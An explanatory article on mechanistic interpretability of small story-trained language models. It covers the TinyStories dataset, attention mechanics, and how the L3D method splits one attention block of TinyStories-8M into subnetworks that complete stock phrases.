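# Interpretable circuits in small language models trained on simple stories

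## Small story models, attention blocks and circuits

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write a story, a program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model stores what it has learned in its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that training adjusts in small steps until the predictions fit the training text. People design the network's layout but don't choose the weights, and looking at the weights doesn't show how the model makes a prediction.

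Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how neural networks compute their outputs. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, compares it to recovering source code from a compiled program. Large models make this hard, so many researchers begin with small ones. Since 2023, several groups have used models trained on simple children's stories, which are small enough to analyze in detail but still write real English. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) split one attention block of such a model into 100 pieces. They judged that most of the pieces did something a person could describe, such as completing a stock phrase or picking up a subject from earlier in the sentence.

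### The TinyStories dataset

Eldan and Li (2023) note in *TinyStories* that language models of around 125 million parameters, such as the smallest GPT-2, could rarely produce more than a few words of consistent English even after long training. One possible explanation was that English itself requires a large network. The other was that the training text caused the problem, because a model trained on Wikipedia has to store an enormous number of facts along with the grammar, and a small model may lack the capacity for both.

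To tell these apart, Eldan and Li wanted a body of text that kept grammar, facts and some reasoning but covered far less of the world. They got the idea from young children, who know the basics of language by age three or four, after hearing much less of it than an adult has. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a child of that age would understand.

The hard part was variety. Asked over and over for a children's story, the big models gave near repeats, even with the randomness of their output turned up. So Eldan and Li collected about 1,500 basic words and sorted them into nouns, verbs and adjectives. For each story they drew one of each at random and required the story to use all three. They also drew a random set of features, such as a dialogue, a plot twist or a bad ending. One prompt asked for "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient" with a bad ending,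 and GPT-3.5 came back with a girl named Lily who decorates her room in an ancient house until a thunderstorm brings the roof down. (Plenty of stock phrasing survived all this, "Once upon a time" above all.)

Eldan and Li trained a family of models on these stories. The models had up to about 80 million parameters and between one and twelve layers, and most took less than a day to train on a single GPU. Each model wrote ten continuations for each of about 50 story openings. Eldan and Li then gave GPT-4 the opening and the continuation, presented as a student's exercise, and asked it to grade the continuation out of ten.

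| Model | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, width 64, 8 layers | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.68 |
| TinyStories, width 256, 2 layers | 7.50 | 7.20 | 6.23 |
| TinyStories, width 256, 8 layers | 7.72 | 8.02 | 6.54 |
| TinyStories, width 768, 1 layer | 7.35 | 7.25 | 6.00 |
| TinyStories, width 768, 8 layers | 8.62 | 9.34 | 7.02 |
| GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 |
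| GPT-4 | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 |

These marks are somewhat suspect because GPT-4 helped write the training stories and then graded the imitations. The small models also had an advantage over GPT-2, which had not been trained specifically on this sort of text. But even without the marks, the sample texts show the main point of the comparison, which is that a few million weights are enough to produce mostly grammatical, mostly consistent English of a narrow kind.

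Eldan and Li found that knowledge of facts seemed to depend more on a model's width (how many numbers it keeps for each token), while keeping track of the context depended more on the number of layers. Their one-layer model got some facts right but failed every prompt that tested context. A model of width 64 got no facts right but stayed consistent with the context several times. The 8.3-million-parameter model falls in between. Given a story in which Alice has an apple and a carrot in her bag and takes out the apple, it correctly continued with the carrot, but when asked whether cows can fly, it answered yes.

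Later work has built on the TinyStories dataset or tried to replace it. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) describes a 22-million-parameter story model designed for interpretability rather than capability, and *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) presents a newer dataset with five models of 1.25 to 35 million parameters.

### The 8-million-parameter model

Chrisman and colleagues worked on the model TinyStories-8M. Its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists it under GPT-Neo, an openly published transformer design, and offers the weights as a 112-megabyte file. An ordinary laptop can run the model.

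The model has 8 layers and a width of 256, so it keeps a vector of 256 numbers at every position in the text. This vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers that stands for the token. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, and the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both blocks compute something from the vector and add the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. Because blocks only add to the stream, a block can remove something only by adding its negative.

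Some of GPT-Neo's attention layers attend to the whole context, and others only to a window of recent tokens. Eldan and Li set the window to 256 tokens and the context to 512. This difference hardly matters for the decomposition, because Chrisman and colleagues used 16-token excerpts, which fit inside the window.

Each attention block has four weight matrices, named query, key, value and output. Each matrix has 256 rows and 256 columns, or 65,536 entries. The output matrix also has a bias, a list of 256 numbers that the block adds at every position regardless of the text. One block therefore has 4 × 65,536 + 256 = 262,400 parameters. All eight attention blocks together have about 2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the model's parameters.

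A block computes attention several times in parallel, in units called attention heads. Each head has its own slice of the four matrices and its own share of the width. With 16 heads in a block of width 256, for example, each head works with vectors of 16 numbers. Elhage and colleagues show that the block's output is exactly the sum of the heads' outputs (plus the bias, if there is one), so researchers can study each head as a separate addition to the residual stream.

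### Attention, step by step

If a story begins "Tom had a ball. He threw the", a good next token is "ball". The vector at the last position began as the embedding of "the", which contains no information about balls, so some attention head has to move that information from earlier in the text. The following example uses invented numbers to show how one head could do this, where $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$.

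The head first computes a query and a key at each position by multiplying the stream with two of its matrices:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j$$

The score for how strongly position $i$ should draw on position $j$ is the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when the vectors point the same way. In the example, the query at "the" could match keys at positions that hold a throwable object. Say the score is 3 for "ball", 1 for "threw" and 0 for each of the six other tokens, including the full stop and "the" itself.

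Next, the softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}$$

The sum runs only over positions up to $i$, since the model cannot use later text. With the scores above, "ball" gets a share of about 0.70, "threw" gets 0.09 and every other token gets about 0.03. Researchers call the full table of these shares the head's attention pattern.

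The pattern settles only where the information comes from. For what to move, the head computes a value vector at each position, mixes the value vectors in the proportions of the pattern, and sends the mixture through the output matrix:

$$v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O r_i$$

The model adds $h_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$. The vector at "the" now contains information mostly from "ball", and later layers or the final prediction can use it.

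Elhage and colleagues point out that one can drop the queries, keys and values from this account altogether. Substituting the definitions gives

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K\, x_j, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Only two matrix products now remain. The query-key product $W_Q^T W_K$ determines which positions a head attends to, and the value-output product $W_O W_V$ determines what each of those positions contributes. Two heads could both connect "the" to "ball" but have different effects. One might make the word "ball" more likely, while the other makes a word for a toy more likely.

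A head's query or key matrix doesn't mean much by itself. Multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix $M$ and $W_K$ by the inverse of $M$'s transpose changes the individual weights but leaves every attention score the same. So an explanation of a head that relies on particular entries of $W_Q$ probably doesn't explain what the head computes.

Elhage and colleagues make two simplifications that do not hold for the 8-million-parameter model. They leave out biases and layer normalization, a step that rescales the stream before each block, and GPT-Neo has both. They also use models with at most two layers and no MLPs, where one can often read $x_j$ as "the token at position $j$". This no longer works in the middle of an eight-layer model, where the vector at "He" may well contain information about Tom that an earlier head put there.

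### Logits, divergences and gradients

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token, so raising the logit of "ball" makes "ball" more likely and every other token less likely.

To compare two predictions, researchers commonly use the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). For probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the next token $t$, it is

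$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as $Q$ gives lower probability to tokens that are likely under $P$. If $P$ gives "ball" 0.8 and "stick" 0.2, while $Q$ gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.19 with natural logarithms. The order of the distributions matters, and swapping them here gives about 0.22.

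The gradient of the divergence lists how fast the divergence changes when each weight is changed very slightly on its own. A single backward pass computes all of these rates. For one attention block, the gradient has 262,400 entries and can be treated as the direction of fastest increase in the divergence, in a space with that many dimensions. It is reliable only for small changes to the weights. How far it can be trusted for larger changes has to be tested experimentally, and much of the work on story models depends on the answer.

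The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its output can take. A 256 by 256 matrix can have any rank up to 256. A rank-one matrix measures how far its input points along one direction and writes that amount along another. Specifying it takes 512 numbers instead of 65,536, which is why methods for splitting up weights favor low ranks. The rank of a head's value-output product is at most the width of the head, since everything has to pass through the short value vector.

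In an ablation, the researcher removes a part of the model, or replaces what it computes, and checks what happens to the output. This is a large change, whereas gradients describe the effect of tiny ones. In the simplest version, which Nanda calls pruning, the researcher stops the model midway, sets a neuron's activation to zero and lets the run continue. (An activation is a number that the model computes for a particular text, whereas a weight stays the same for all texts.) If the model then stops predicting "ball" but still makes other predictions well, the part probably mattered for that prediction. The part's activation may never be zero in normal use, so researchers often substitute an average or the activation from another text.

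### Circuits, and why heads may be the wrong unit

Nanda defines a feature as a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this token is the last token of the phrase Eiffel Tower". He defines a circuit as the part of the model that computes some features from earlier ones in a way people can understand. He says that both terms are fuzzy.

The best-known example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. If "Tom Brown" occurred earlier in a text and "Tom" appears again, the circuit makes "Brown" more likely. It requires two attention heads in different layers. The first head records the previous token at each position. The second, at the new "Tom", attends to a position marked as following "Tom" and copies the token there. Elhage and colleagues found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers, which makes sense, since the second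 head needs the output of the first.

So one computation can be spread over several heads. Someone who examined only the second head would see it attend to a different earlier word in each text and might never work out the rule.

Conversely, one part can serve several computations. Nanda uses "superposition" to mean that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. Chrisman and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into a layer of two numbers and then restore them. Five directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular. If they are evenly spaced, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, and a reading along one direction picks up about 31 percent of whatever lies along its neighbour. This interference seldom does damage because few features are active at the same time. However, neither of the two numbers represents a single feature, so labelling them individually would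 not work.

An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons some claim to be natural units. No such function acts on the individual entries of queries, keys, values or the residual stream, so their single coordinates have no particular meaning. The obvious unit in an attention block is therefore the head. Eldan and Li reported that heads in their small models have clear and meaningful attention patterns, and for some heads the pattern may be a complete description. The heads do compute separately, but designers choose that division before training, and nothing forces the trained model to put one computation in each head.

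Chrisman and colleagues extend the idea of superposition from activations to weights. They expect circuits in real models to share weights, and think it very unlikely that each circuit has its own weights or even a direction in weight space perpendicular to all the others. Either arrangement would limit how many circuits a block could hold. They therefore look for what they call subnetworks, which are directions in the space of all 262,400 weights of the block that matter a lot for some texts and hardly at all for others. A subnetwork can span several heads, and two subnetworks can use the same weight.

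They aren't sure that this definition is right either. It would not count a computation as a subnetwork if every text relied on it and more specific computations built on it. They leave open whether a decomposition should include such a computation.

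## How an attention block is split into subnetworks

Chrisman and colleagues look for subnetworks with a method called Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, or L3D. It computes a gradient for each of many texts, then searches for a short list of directions in weight space that can approximately rebuild all of these gradients, using only a few directions for each text. Each direction on the list is a subnetwork.

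### Why most directions do not matter for a given text

L3D assumes that, for any one text, most ways of changing the weights leave the output unchanged. This assumption builds on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how the shape of weight space affects what a model learns. According to this theory, large models are highly degenerate, meaning that many different settings of the weights fit the training text equally well, so the weights can move along certain directions without making the predictions worse. Chrisman and colleagues expect even more of these directions for a smaller set of texts, such as a single story, because fewer predictions have to stay the same.

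A simple count supports this for the story model, at least for very small changes to the weights. An attention block has 262,400 weights, but they can affect the prediction at one position only through the 256 numbers in the final residual stream at that position. So at most 256 independent directions in weight space affect that prediction. For all 16 predictions in a 16-token excerpt, the limit is 4,096 directions, which is under 2 percent of the total.

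However, the same count holds for an untrained network with this layout, so it isn't evidence that subnetworks exist. L3D relies on the stronger assumption that the directions that matter for one text also matter for others. Otherwise, 100 directions could not cover most of those that matter across thousands of texts. Running the method is the only way to find out whether directions recur like this.

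L3D also assumes that gradients, which describe only tiny changes, are a good measure of what matters. Chrisman and colleagues defend this by citing two other techniques. In attribution patching, researchers use gradients to decide which activations to replace in order to change a model's output, and the replacements often work. In steering, they add the difference between the activations for two texts to the model's activations to shift its behavior, and this can work even when they add more than the original difference. Chrisman and colleagues find it somewhat surprising that local approximations work so well, and suspect the reason is that large models have more weights than they need. If they are right, gradients are probably harder to rely on in a model with 8 million parameters, which has far fewer spare weights.

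### Why an attention block

Sparse dictionary learning is the most popular way to break down what a model computes. Researchers record a model's activations on many texts and train a small extra network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a long list of directions, called the dictionary. These entries often correspond to features that people can recognize. But even a good dictionary can only be used to identify which features are present at some point in the model, not which weights computed them.

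Attention blocks have been difficult to analyze with dictionaries, and Chrisman and colleagues say they chose one for this reason. The interpretability company Goodfire likewise notes that researchers have struggled to use the same activation-based method on both attention layers and MLPs. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried several ways of studying attention features in superposition. They found significant evidence of such superposition in real language models, but they present the work as preliminary, comparable to results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

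*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) describes these outputs in its subtitle as a challenge for sparse dictionary learning, but it also cites a 2024 post by Kissane and colleagues titled "Sparse autoencoders work on attention layer outputs", so it would be too strong to say that dictionaries fail on attention. Even a dictionary that works covers only what the block writes to the residual stream. Why a head attended to one position and not another depends on the query and key matrices, which L3D includes in the decomposition.

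Chrisman and colleagues decomposed only one block, rather than several together or the whole model, to save memory and computing time. They wanted a block from the middle of the model because subnetworks in an early block might just correspond to individual tokens, and those in a late block to next-token predictions.

### The reference output

To get a gradient, L3D needs a number that changes when the weights change. It uses the divergence between the model's output and a second output, because the divergence between the model's output and itself is at its minimum, where the gradient is zero. Chrisman and colleagues call the second output the reference output, and they considered three candidates for it.

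One option was a uniform output, which for a language model means giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability. This ignores what the model's outputs normally look like, and the researchers expected it to favor subnetworks that push outputs to especially high or low values.

Another option was the mean of the model's outputs over many texts. This mean comes from the data, but it can erase the relationships between tokens. An average over thousands of stories gives some probability to "Lily", "the", "park" and the full stop all at once, and the model may not predict that mixture for any actual text.

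They chose the third candidate, the model's output for another text picked at random, which is always an output the model really produces. The drawback is noise, since the same text gives a different gradient each time it is paired with a new one, which could slow training. They considered this option the most principled and least biased of the three but didn't test the choice rigorously. In early prototypes on toy models, all three gave reasonable results, and the random pairing caused no trouble with convergence.

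For example, a text that ends with "Thank" leads the model to strongly predict "you", and a randomly chosen partner text might lead it to predict "park". The gradient then describes how to change the weights to make the first prediction less like the second or, with the sign reversed, more like it. Another partner might lead the model to predict "Lily", which would give a different gradient. Both gradients involve the probability of "you", so whatever part of the block supports "you" should show up in both. Neither gradient depends on the word that actually came next in the story, so L3D decomposes the model's mistakes in the same way as its correct predictions.

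The order of the two outputs in the KL divergence also matters. Suppose the model gives "you" a probability of 0.99 and one other token 0.01, while the reference gives each of them 0.5. As the logit of "you" rises, the divergence grows at a rate of about 0.045 if the model's output comes first and 0.49 if the reference does. So with the model's output first, texts with a nearly certain next word have very small gradients, and L3D would mostly ignore them. Chrisman and colleagues put the model's output first in their general formula, but that formula also covers other kinds of divergence, and they don't discuss the order for KL.

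### From gradients to subnetworks

Write $f(x_i, W)$ for the model's output on text $x_i$ with weights $W$, and $W_0$ for the weights that the model actually has. For each text in a batch, L3D picks another text $x_r$ from the batch at random and computes the gradient of the divergence between the two outputs:

$$g_i = \nabla_W D\big(f(x_i, W),\, f(x_r)\big)\Big|_{W = W_0}$$

L3D multiplies this gradient by a matrix $V^{in}$, which has one row for each subnetwork:

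$$c_i = V^{in} g_i$$

With 100 subnetworks, $c_i$ contains 100 coefficients. Each one measures how strongly a subnetwork figures in the gradient. L3D then keeps the coefficients with the largest absolute values, sets the rest to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix, $V^{out}$, to get back to weight space:

$$\hat g_i = V^{out} \Lambda_i\, c_i$$

Here $\Lambda_i$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coefficient that L3D keeps and a 0 for each of the others. The columns of $V^{out}$ are the subnetworks. Each column has 262,400 entries, which form four matrices and a bias, like the block's own weights.

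Finally, L3D compares the rebuilt gradient with the original:

$$L = \frac{\lVert g - \hat g \rVert_2}{\lVert g \rVert_2}$$

The double bars stand for the ordinary length of a vector. An error of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and a reconstruction of all zeros would have an error of 1. L3D adjusts $V^{in}$ and $V^{out}$ to reduce this error, then moves to the next batch. The story model's weights stay fixed throughout.

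After every adjustment, L3D rescales each column of $V^{out}$ to length 1. Chrisman and colleagues do this to keep the two matrices at a similar scale. It also prevents training from making a column half as long and the matching row of $V^{in}$ twice as long. That change would leave the reconstruction the same but double the subnetwork's coefficient, which would push other subnetworks out of the selection.

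Chrisman and colleagues keep the top 10 percent of all coefficients in a batch. A batch of 32 texts with 100 subnetworks has 3,200 coefficients, so they keep 320. That is 10 per text on average, but one text might have 25 and another only 3, which makes sense if some texts require more computation than others. Keeping 10 percent also fixes the average activation fraction across all 100 subnetworks at 0.1.

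Keeping only a few coefficients per text makes the individual directions meaningful, because L3D then has to find directions that match what the texts have in common. Suppose a weight space has two dimensions, and the gradient is (1, 0) for half of the texts and (0, 1) for the other half. If L3D could keep both coefficients, any pair of perpendicular directions would rebuild all the gradients perfectly, so there would be no reason to prefer one pair. If it can keep only one per text, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) still give no error, but the same pair rotated by 45 degrees gives an error of 0.71.

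The design resembles a sparse autoencoder, with $V^{in}$ as the encoder and $V^{out}$ as the decoder. One difference is that coefficients can be negative. A subnetwork has no preferred sign, so L3D may find either a direction or its opposite. Also, a sparse autoencoder's dictionary usually has more entries than the activations have dimensions, but here there are only 100 directions for a space of 262,400 dimensions.

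L3D learns $V^{in}$ separately because subnetworks can overlap. Suppose two subnetworks point along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and a gradient consists only of the second. Its dot product with the first is 0.6, as if the first subnetwork were also involved. But if the row of $V^{in}$ for the first subnetwork is (1, −0.75), its dot product is 1 with the first direction and 0 with the second. So separate matrices can at least partly undo the interference from shared weights.

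L3D breaks down gradients, so its subnetworks don't add up to the attention block. One can move the weights a chosen distance $\delta$ along a subnetwork $v_k$ and compute $f(x, W_0 + \delta v_k)$, but one can't remove 99 of the subnetworks and run the model on what remains. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method from earlier in 2025, instead splits the weights themselves into pieces that add up to the original model.

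### A small example

Suppose that a model has only three weights and that the gradient for some text is (2, 1, 0). L3D has found three subnetworks, (1, 0, 0), (0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0.8, −0.6). All have length 1 and they are perpendicular to each other, so $V^{in}$ can simply take the dot product with each one. The coefficients are

$$2 \cdot 1 = 2, \qquad 1 \cdot 0.6 = 0.6, \qquad 1 \cdot 0.8 = 0.8$$

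If L3D keeps only the largest coefficient, it rebuilds (2, 0, 0). The missing part is (0, 1, 0), which has length 1, and the original gradient has length $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.236$. The error is 1 / 2.236, or 0.447.

If it keeps two coefficients, it adds 0.8 times the third subnetwork and gets (2, 0.64, −0.48). The missing part is now (0, 0.36, 0.48), which has length 0.6, so the error falls to 0.268. With all three, the error would be zero.

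The third weight has a value of zero in the original gradient, but the two-coefficient reconstruction gives it −0.48. Adding the second subnetwork would have cancelled that value. So a reconstruction can include weights that have nothing to do with the text, only because they belong to a subnetwork that otherwise fits.

A second text in the same batch might have the gradient (0, 0.3, 0.4), which is exactly half of the second subnetwork, so its coefficients are 0, 0.5 and 0. If L3D keeps the two largest of the six coefficients in the batch, it keeps 2 and 0.8, which both belong to the first text. L3D then reconstructs none of the second text's gradient, although the second subnetwork alone would reconstruct it perfectly. The error for the two texts together, treating their gradients as one long vector, is still only 0.341. So the error for a batch can be low even when L3D doesn't explain some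 of its texts at all, and these are likely to be the ones with small gradients.

### Low-rank subnetworks

Storing $V^{in}$ and $V^{out}$ in full for the story model would take about 52 million numbers, more than six times the model's parameter count. Chrisman and colleagues avoid this by limiting the rank of each subnetwork. They also expect a real circuit to have lower rank than the whole model, since it handles fewer features.

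They use the Tucker decomposition, which writes a large array of numbers as a small core array combined with one factor matrix for each dimension. For a weight matrix, this comes to

$$V = U_1\, G\, U_2^T$$

For the story model, the core $G$ is 25 by 25, and $U_1$ and $U_2$ are 256 by 25. Together they contain 13,425 numbers, about a fifth of the 65,536 in a full matrix. (For an ordinary matrix, this is just a low-rank factorization with an extra matrix in the middle. The Tucker form also covers arrays with more dimensions, such as the weights of the image model that they decomposed as well.)

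The rank limit of 25 is fairly loose. Each position in a text adds a rank-one matrix to the gradient of a weight matrix, so a 16-token excerpt gives a gradient of rank 16 at most, and a rank-25 subnetwork can hold the whole gradient of one such excerpt. A subnetwork can also have a higher rank than an attention head, whose slice of a weight matrix has rank 16 at most if the block has 16 heads. The method therefore doesn't force a subnetwork to be simpler than a head, and one subnetwork could well contain several unrelated operations that tend to occur in the same texts. Later methods, such as stochastic parameter decomposition, use rank-one pieces instead.

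### The run on the story model

Chrisman and colleagues used these settings for TinyStories-8M:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Subnetworks | 100 |
| Training texts | 10,000 random excerpts of 16 tokens |
| Passes through the texts | 100 |
| Learning rate | 0.005, multiplied by 0.8 every 10 passes |
| Coefficients kept | 10 percent of each batch |
| Core for each weight matrix | 25 by 25 |
| Core for the output bias | 25 |
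| Reconstruction error | 40 percent |

L3D draws new reference outputs on every pass, so it compares each text with about a hundred of them over the whole run. This produces a million gradients from only 160,000 tokens of text. Chrisman and colleagues say they used minimal computing power, did little tuning, and chose the block, the number of subnetworks and the rank more or less arbitrarily. They present the results as preliminary and mostly qualitative.

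It isn't entirely clear which attention block was decomposed. The paper's text refers to block 7, but the list of decomposed parameters contains `transformer.h.4`, which is the fifth of eight blocks because the numbering starts at zero. Block 7 would be the last or second to last block, depending on whether the text counts from zero or one, and neither fits the stated aim of choosing a middle layer. For the image model, the text refers to block 4 and the parameter list contains `features.7`, so it looks as if someone swapped the two numbers. The parameter list is more likely to be correct, because names like these usually come straight from the program. If it is, three more layers process the block's output before the model makes its prediction, so a subnetwork's effect on the next word may depend a lot on those layers.

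The 40 percent error is easy to misread. It is a ratio of lengths, while researchers who work with dictionaries often report the share of variance that a reconstruction captures, which uses squared lengths. In the example with three weights, keeping one coefficient gave an error of 0.447. But the missing part had a squared length of 1 and the whole gradient had a squared length of 5, so the reconstruction missed only a fifth by that measure. Squaring 0.40 in the same way gives 0.16. Going by the formula in the paper, then, the subnetworks captured about 84 percent of the squared length of the gradients, not 60 percent. (This is only roughly comparable to a share of variance, which measures deviations from an average, and squaring an average error isn't quite the same as averaging the squares.)

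The rest could have been lost in two obvious ways. With 100 subnetworks, every reconstruction has to lie in a space of at most 100 dimensions, and the gradients of 10,000 texts could easily extend beyond it. L3D also keeps only 10 percent of the coefficients. Chrisman and colleagues mention the small number of subnetworks as a possible cause. For some of their toy models, they blame the selection of coefficients, because they kept the 10 percent setting even where it was clearly too low. Rebuilding the story model's gradients from all 100 coefficients would help separate the two causes, but they don't report this. They also don't report how well 100 directions from a simpler method, such as the principal components of the gradients, would do, so it's hard to say whether 40 percent is a good result.

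A lower error wouldn't necessarily mean better subnetworks. Chrisman and colleagues ran L3D with similar settings on one block of MobileNetV3-Small, a small image classifier, and got an error of 23 percent. But many of those subnetworks seemed harder to interpret than the ones from the story model, and 40 percent were dead, meaning L3D never selected them. Chrisman and colleagues suspect some subnetworks respond to shapes that are hard to notice in whole images. People may also find it easier to spot a pattern in five short texts than in five pictures.

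### Top texts and top logits

After training, a subnetwork is still only a list of 262,400 numbers. To find out what it does, Chrisman and colleagues look for the texts on which it matters most. They define the impact of subnetwork $v_k$ on text $x_i$, for one reference output $y_j$, as the absolute value of its coefficient, and then take the average over $n$ reference outputs:

$$I(x_i, v_k) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left| V^{in}_{k,:}\, \nabla_W D\big(f(x_i, W),\, y_j\big) \right|$$

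They used 10,000 additional texts with 10 reference outputs each. Averaging over partners matters because any single partner might be unusual. Taking the absolute value first keeps coefficients with opposite signs from cancelling. If a subnetwork has a coefficient of 0.5 with one partner and −0.3 with another, its impact is 0.4, whereas a plain average would give 0.1.

For each subnetwork, the paper then shows the five texts with the highest impact. Each text stops at the token where the subnetwork had the most effect, so the reader sees the model's input for the affected prediction. For one subnetwork, all five texts end in "Thank".

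The top five texts are a very small sample of the texts on which a subnetwork is active. A subnetwork with an activation fraction of 0.1 is active on roughly 1,000 texts out of 10,000, and the top five may not resemble the other 995. Among the ten subnetworks that Chrisman and colleagues selected as their favorites, the activation fraction ranges from 0.023 to 0.411. The top texts are probably a better guide at the low end of that range, where a subnetwork is active on fewer texts. At the high end, a subnetwork is active on about 41% of texts, which hardly fits the idea that a subnetwork matters for a few texts and not for the rest.

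The ranking also depends on the size of the gradients, because impact isn't divided by the gradient's length. A text with a very large gradient can therefore rank high for several subnetworks, even if none of them accounts for much of that gradient.

The top texts show when a subnetwork matters, but not what it does to the prediction. For this, Chrisman and colleagues compute how fast each logit changes when they move the weights slightly along the subnetwork:

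$$\left| \nabla_\delta f(x_i, W_0 + \delta v_k) \right|_{\delta = 0}$$

They list the five tokens with the largest absolute values for each text. For a text that ends in "Thank", the first token is "you", which suggests that the subnetwork is involved in completing the phrase. But because the values are absolute, the list doesn't show which tokens the subnetwork makes more likely and which it makes less likely.

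Below "you", the same lists include word fragments such as "ptions" and "opes", which are unlikely to follow "Thank". These don't necessarily mean that the subnetwork does something strange, because the published lists use raw changes in logits. If a token starts with a probability of one in a billion, its logit can rise quite a bit while the token remains very unlikely. And if every logit rose by the same large amount, every token would get a large value even though the probabilities wouldn't change at all. Weighting each change by the token's probability would remove most of the fragments. Without that weighting, it makes sense to rely mainly on the tokens that could plausibly come next.

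## Subnetworks that complete fixed phrases and word pairs

Chrisman and colleagues print the top texts and top logits of every active subnetwork and leave most of the interpretation to the reader. The subnetworks for stock phrases are the easiest to recognize, because their top texts stop at the same point in the same phrase. These are eight of the clearest:

| Subnetwork | Activation fraction | Where the five top texts stop | Example | First logits for the example |
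|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0.023 | "Thank" (all five) | Ben smiled and said, "Thank | you, ptions, opes |
| 5 | 0.107 | "Once upon" (all five) | became good friends. Once upon | a, an, clip |
| 43 | 0.009 | "a time, there" (all five) | truck all day long. Once upon a time, there | was, ixtures, manship |
| 0 | 0.072 | "From that" (all five) | tummy hurt. From that | day, side, Balls |
| 61 | 0.151 | "From that" (four) | up on the fridge. From that | night, moment, morning |
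| 18 | 0.060 | "shook his" or "shaking his" (three), "look at each" or "looked at each" (two) | Tom said, shaking his | head, neck, chin |
| 77 | 0.073 | "had an" or "have an" (four) | Then, Lily's daddy had an | idea, kins, ges |
| 51 | 0.051 | "Tim" (all five) | at the campsite, Tim | my, Christ, ISON |

Even here, some of the lists are mixed. The fifth text for subnetwork 77 stops partway through a word, at "Max w", and the fifth for subnetwork 61 ends in "Tom was", with "happy" as the first logit. Subnetwork 18 covers both "shaking his head" and "look at each other". Characters do both between lines of dialogue, but L3D may have combined two unrelated completions into one direction, which the loose rank limit allows.

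Several subnetworks can also be involved in the same phrase. Like subnetwork 0, subnetwork 81 has "From that" in all five of its top texts and "day" as its first logit, and the two share two of those texts. Subnetwork 61 ranks some of the same texts highly but never lists "day" for them. Perhaps subnetworks 0 and 81 change how likely "day" is, while 61 shifts probability among "moment", "night" and other alternatives. It's also possible that the model does all of this in one computation, and that L3D splits it into three because three directions reconstruct the gradients better than one.

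These lists also suggest that the reference output probably came first in the KL divergence. L3D used several subnetworks for nearly certain words like the "you" after "Thank", which it would mostly have ignored if the model's output had come first.

### The opening sentence of a story

Many stories in the dataset begin with something like "Once upon a time, there was a little girl named Lily." L3D found at least one subnetwork for almost every step of this sentence:

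| Text so far ends in | Subnetwork | First logits |
|---|---|---|
| Once upon | 5 | a, an |
| Once upon | 33 | the, time |
| Once upon a | 80 | week, few, day |
| Once upon a time | 86 | there, at, in |
| a time, | 73 | in, a, the |
| a time, there | 43 | was |
| there was | 45 | an, the, one |
| a little | 66 | girl, boy |
| a little girl | 95 | named |
| girl named | 84 | Lily |
| named Lily. | 24 | She, He |

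(Some of the lists leave out the most obvious next word, such as "time" after "Once upon a", which makes them harder to label.)

This doesn't mean that the model has a separate mechanism for each word. The gradient of the output matrix depends on which logits would have to change, and those differ between a text that leads to "was" and one that leads to "Lily". L3D would therefore tend to separate the two even if the model handled the whole opening with one mechanism, for example by recognizing that a story has just begun. So it's safer to treat each subnetwork as a direction that affects a particular prediction than as a part that makes the prediction.

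### Pairs that depend only on the current token

The model can predict "you" from "Thank" without using any earlier token, and could do so even with no layers. Elhage and colleagues show that a transformer without layers, which multiplies the current token's embedding by the final matrix, can learn how often each token follows another. In larger models, this direct path from embedding to prediction often helps with pairs that grammar doesn't explain, such as "Barack" and "Obama". In children's stories, "upon" and "a" are probably another such pair, since "upon" rarely appears outside "Once upon a time".

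After "that", however, "day" is a good guess only because "From" comes first. Other texts in L3D's table continue "that" with "Lily was suffering" and "he needed to be more". Similarly, "his" leads to "head" after "shook" but could lead to "friends" or "toy" elsewhere, and "an" leads to "idea" mainly after "had" or "have". Predicting "was" after "there" also takes some context, because "there" can end a sentence. "Each" requires less context because "other" is a good guess most of the time, though the stories also contain phrases like "each doll".

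"Tim" looks like a case where the current token is enough, but it isn't quite. The model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, cuts "Timmy" into "Tim" and "my", and the stories have boys called Tim as well as boys called Timmy. To choose correctly, the model has to look back for an earlier mention of the name. In four of the five top texts for subnetwork 51, the excerpt contains no earlier mention, so the model can only go by how common the two names are. (The fifth begins with "my.", which could be the end of an earlier "Timmy".)

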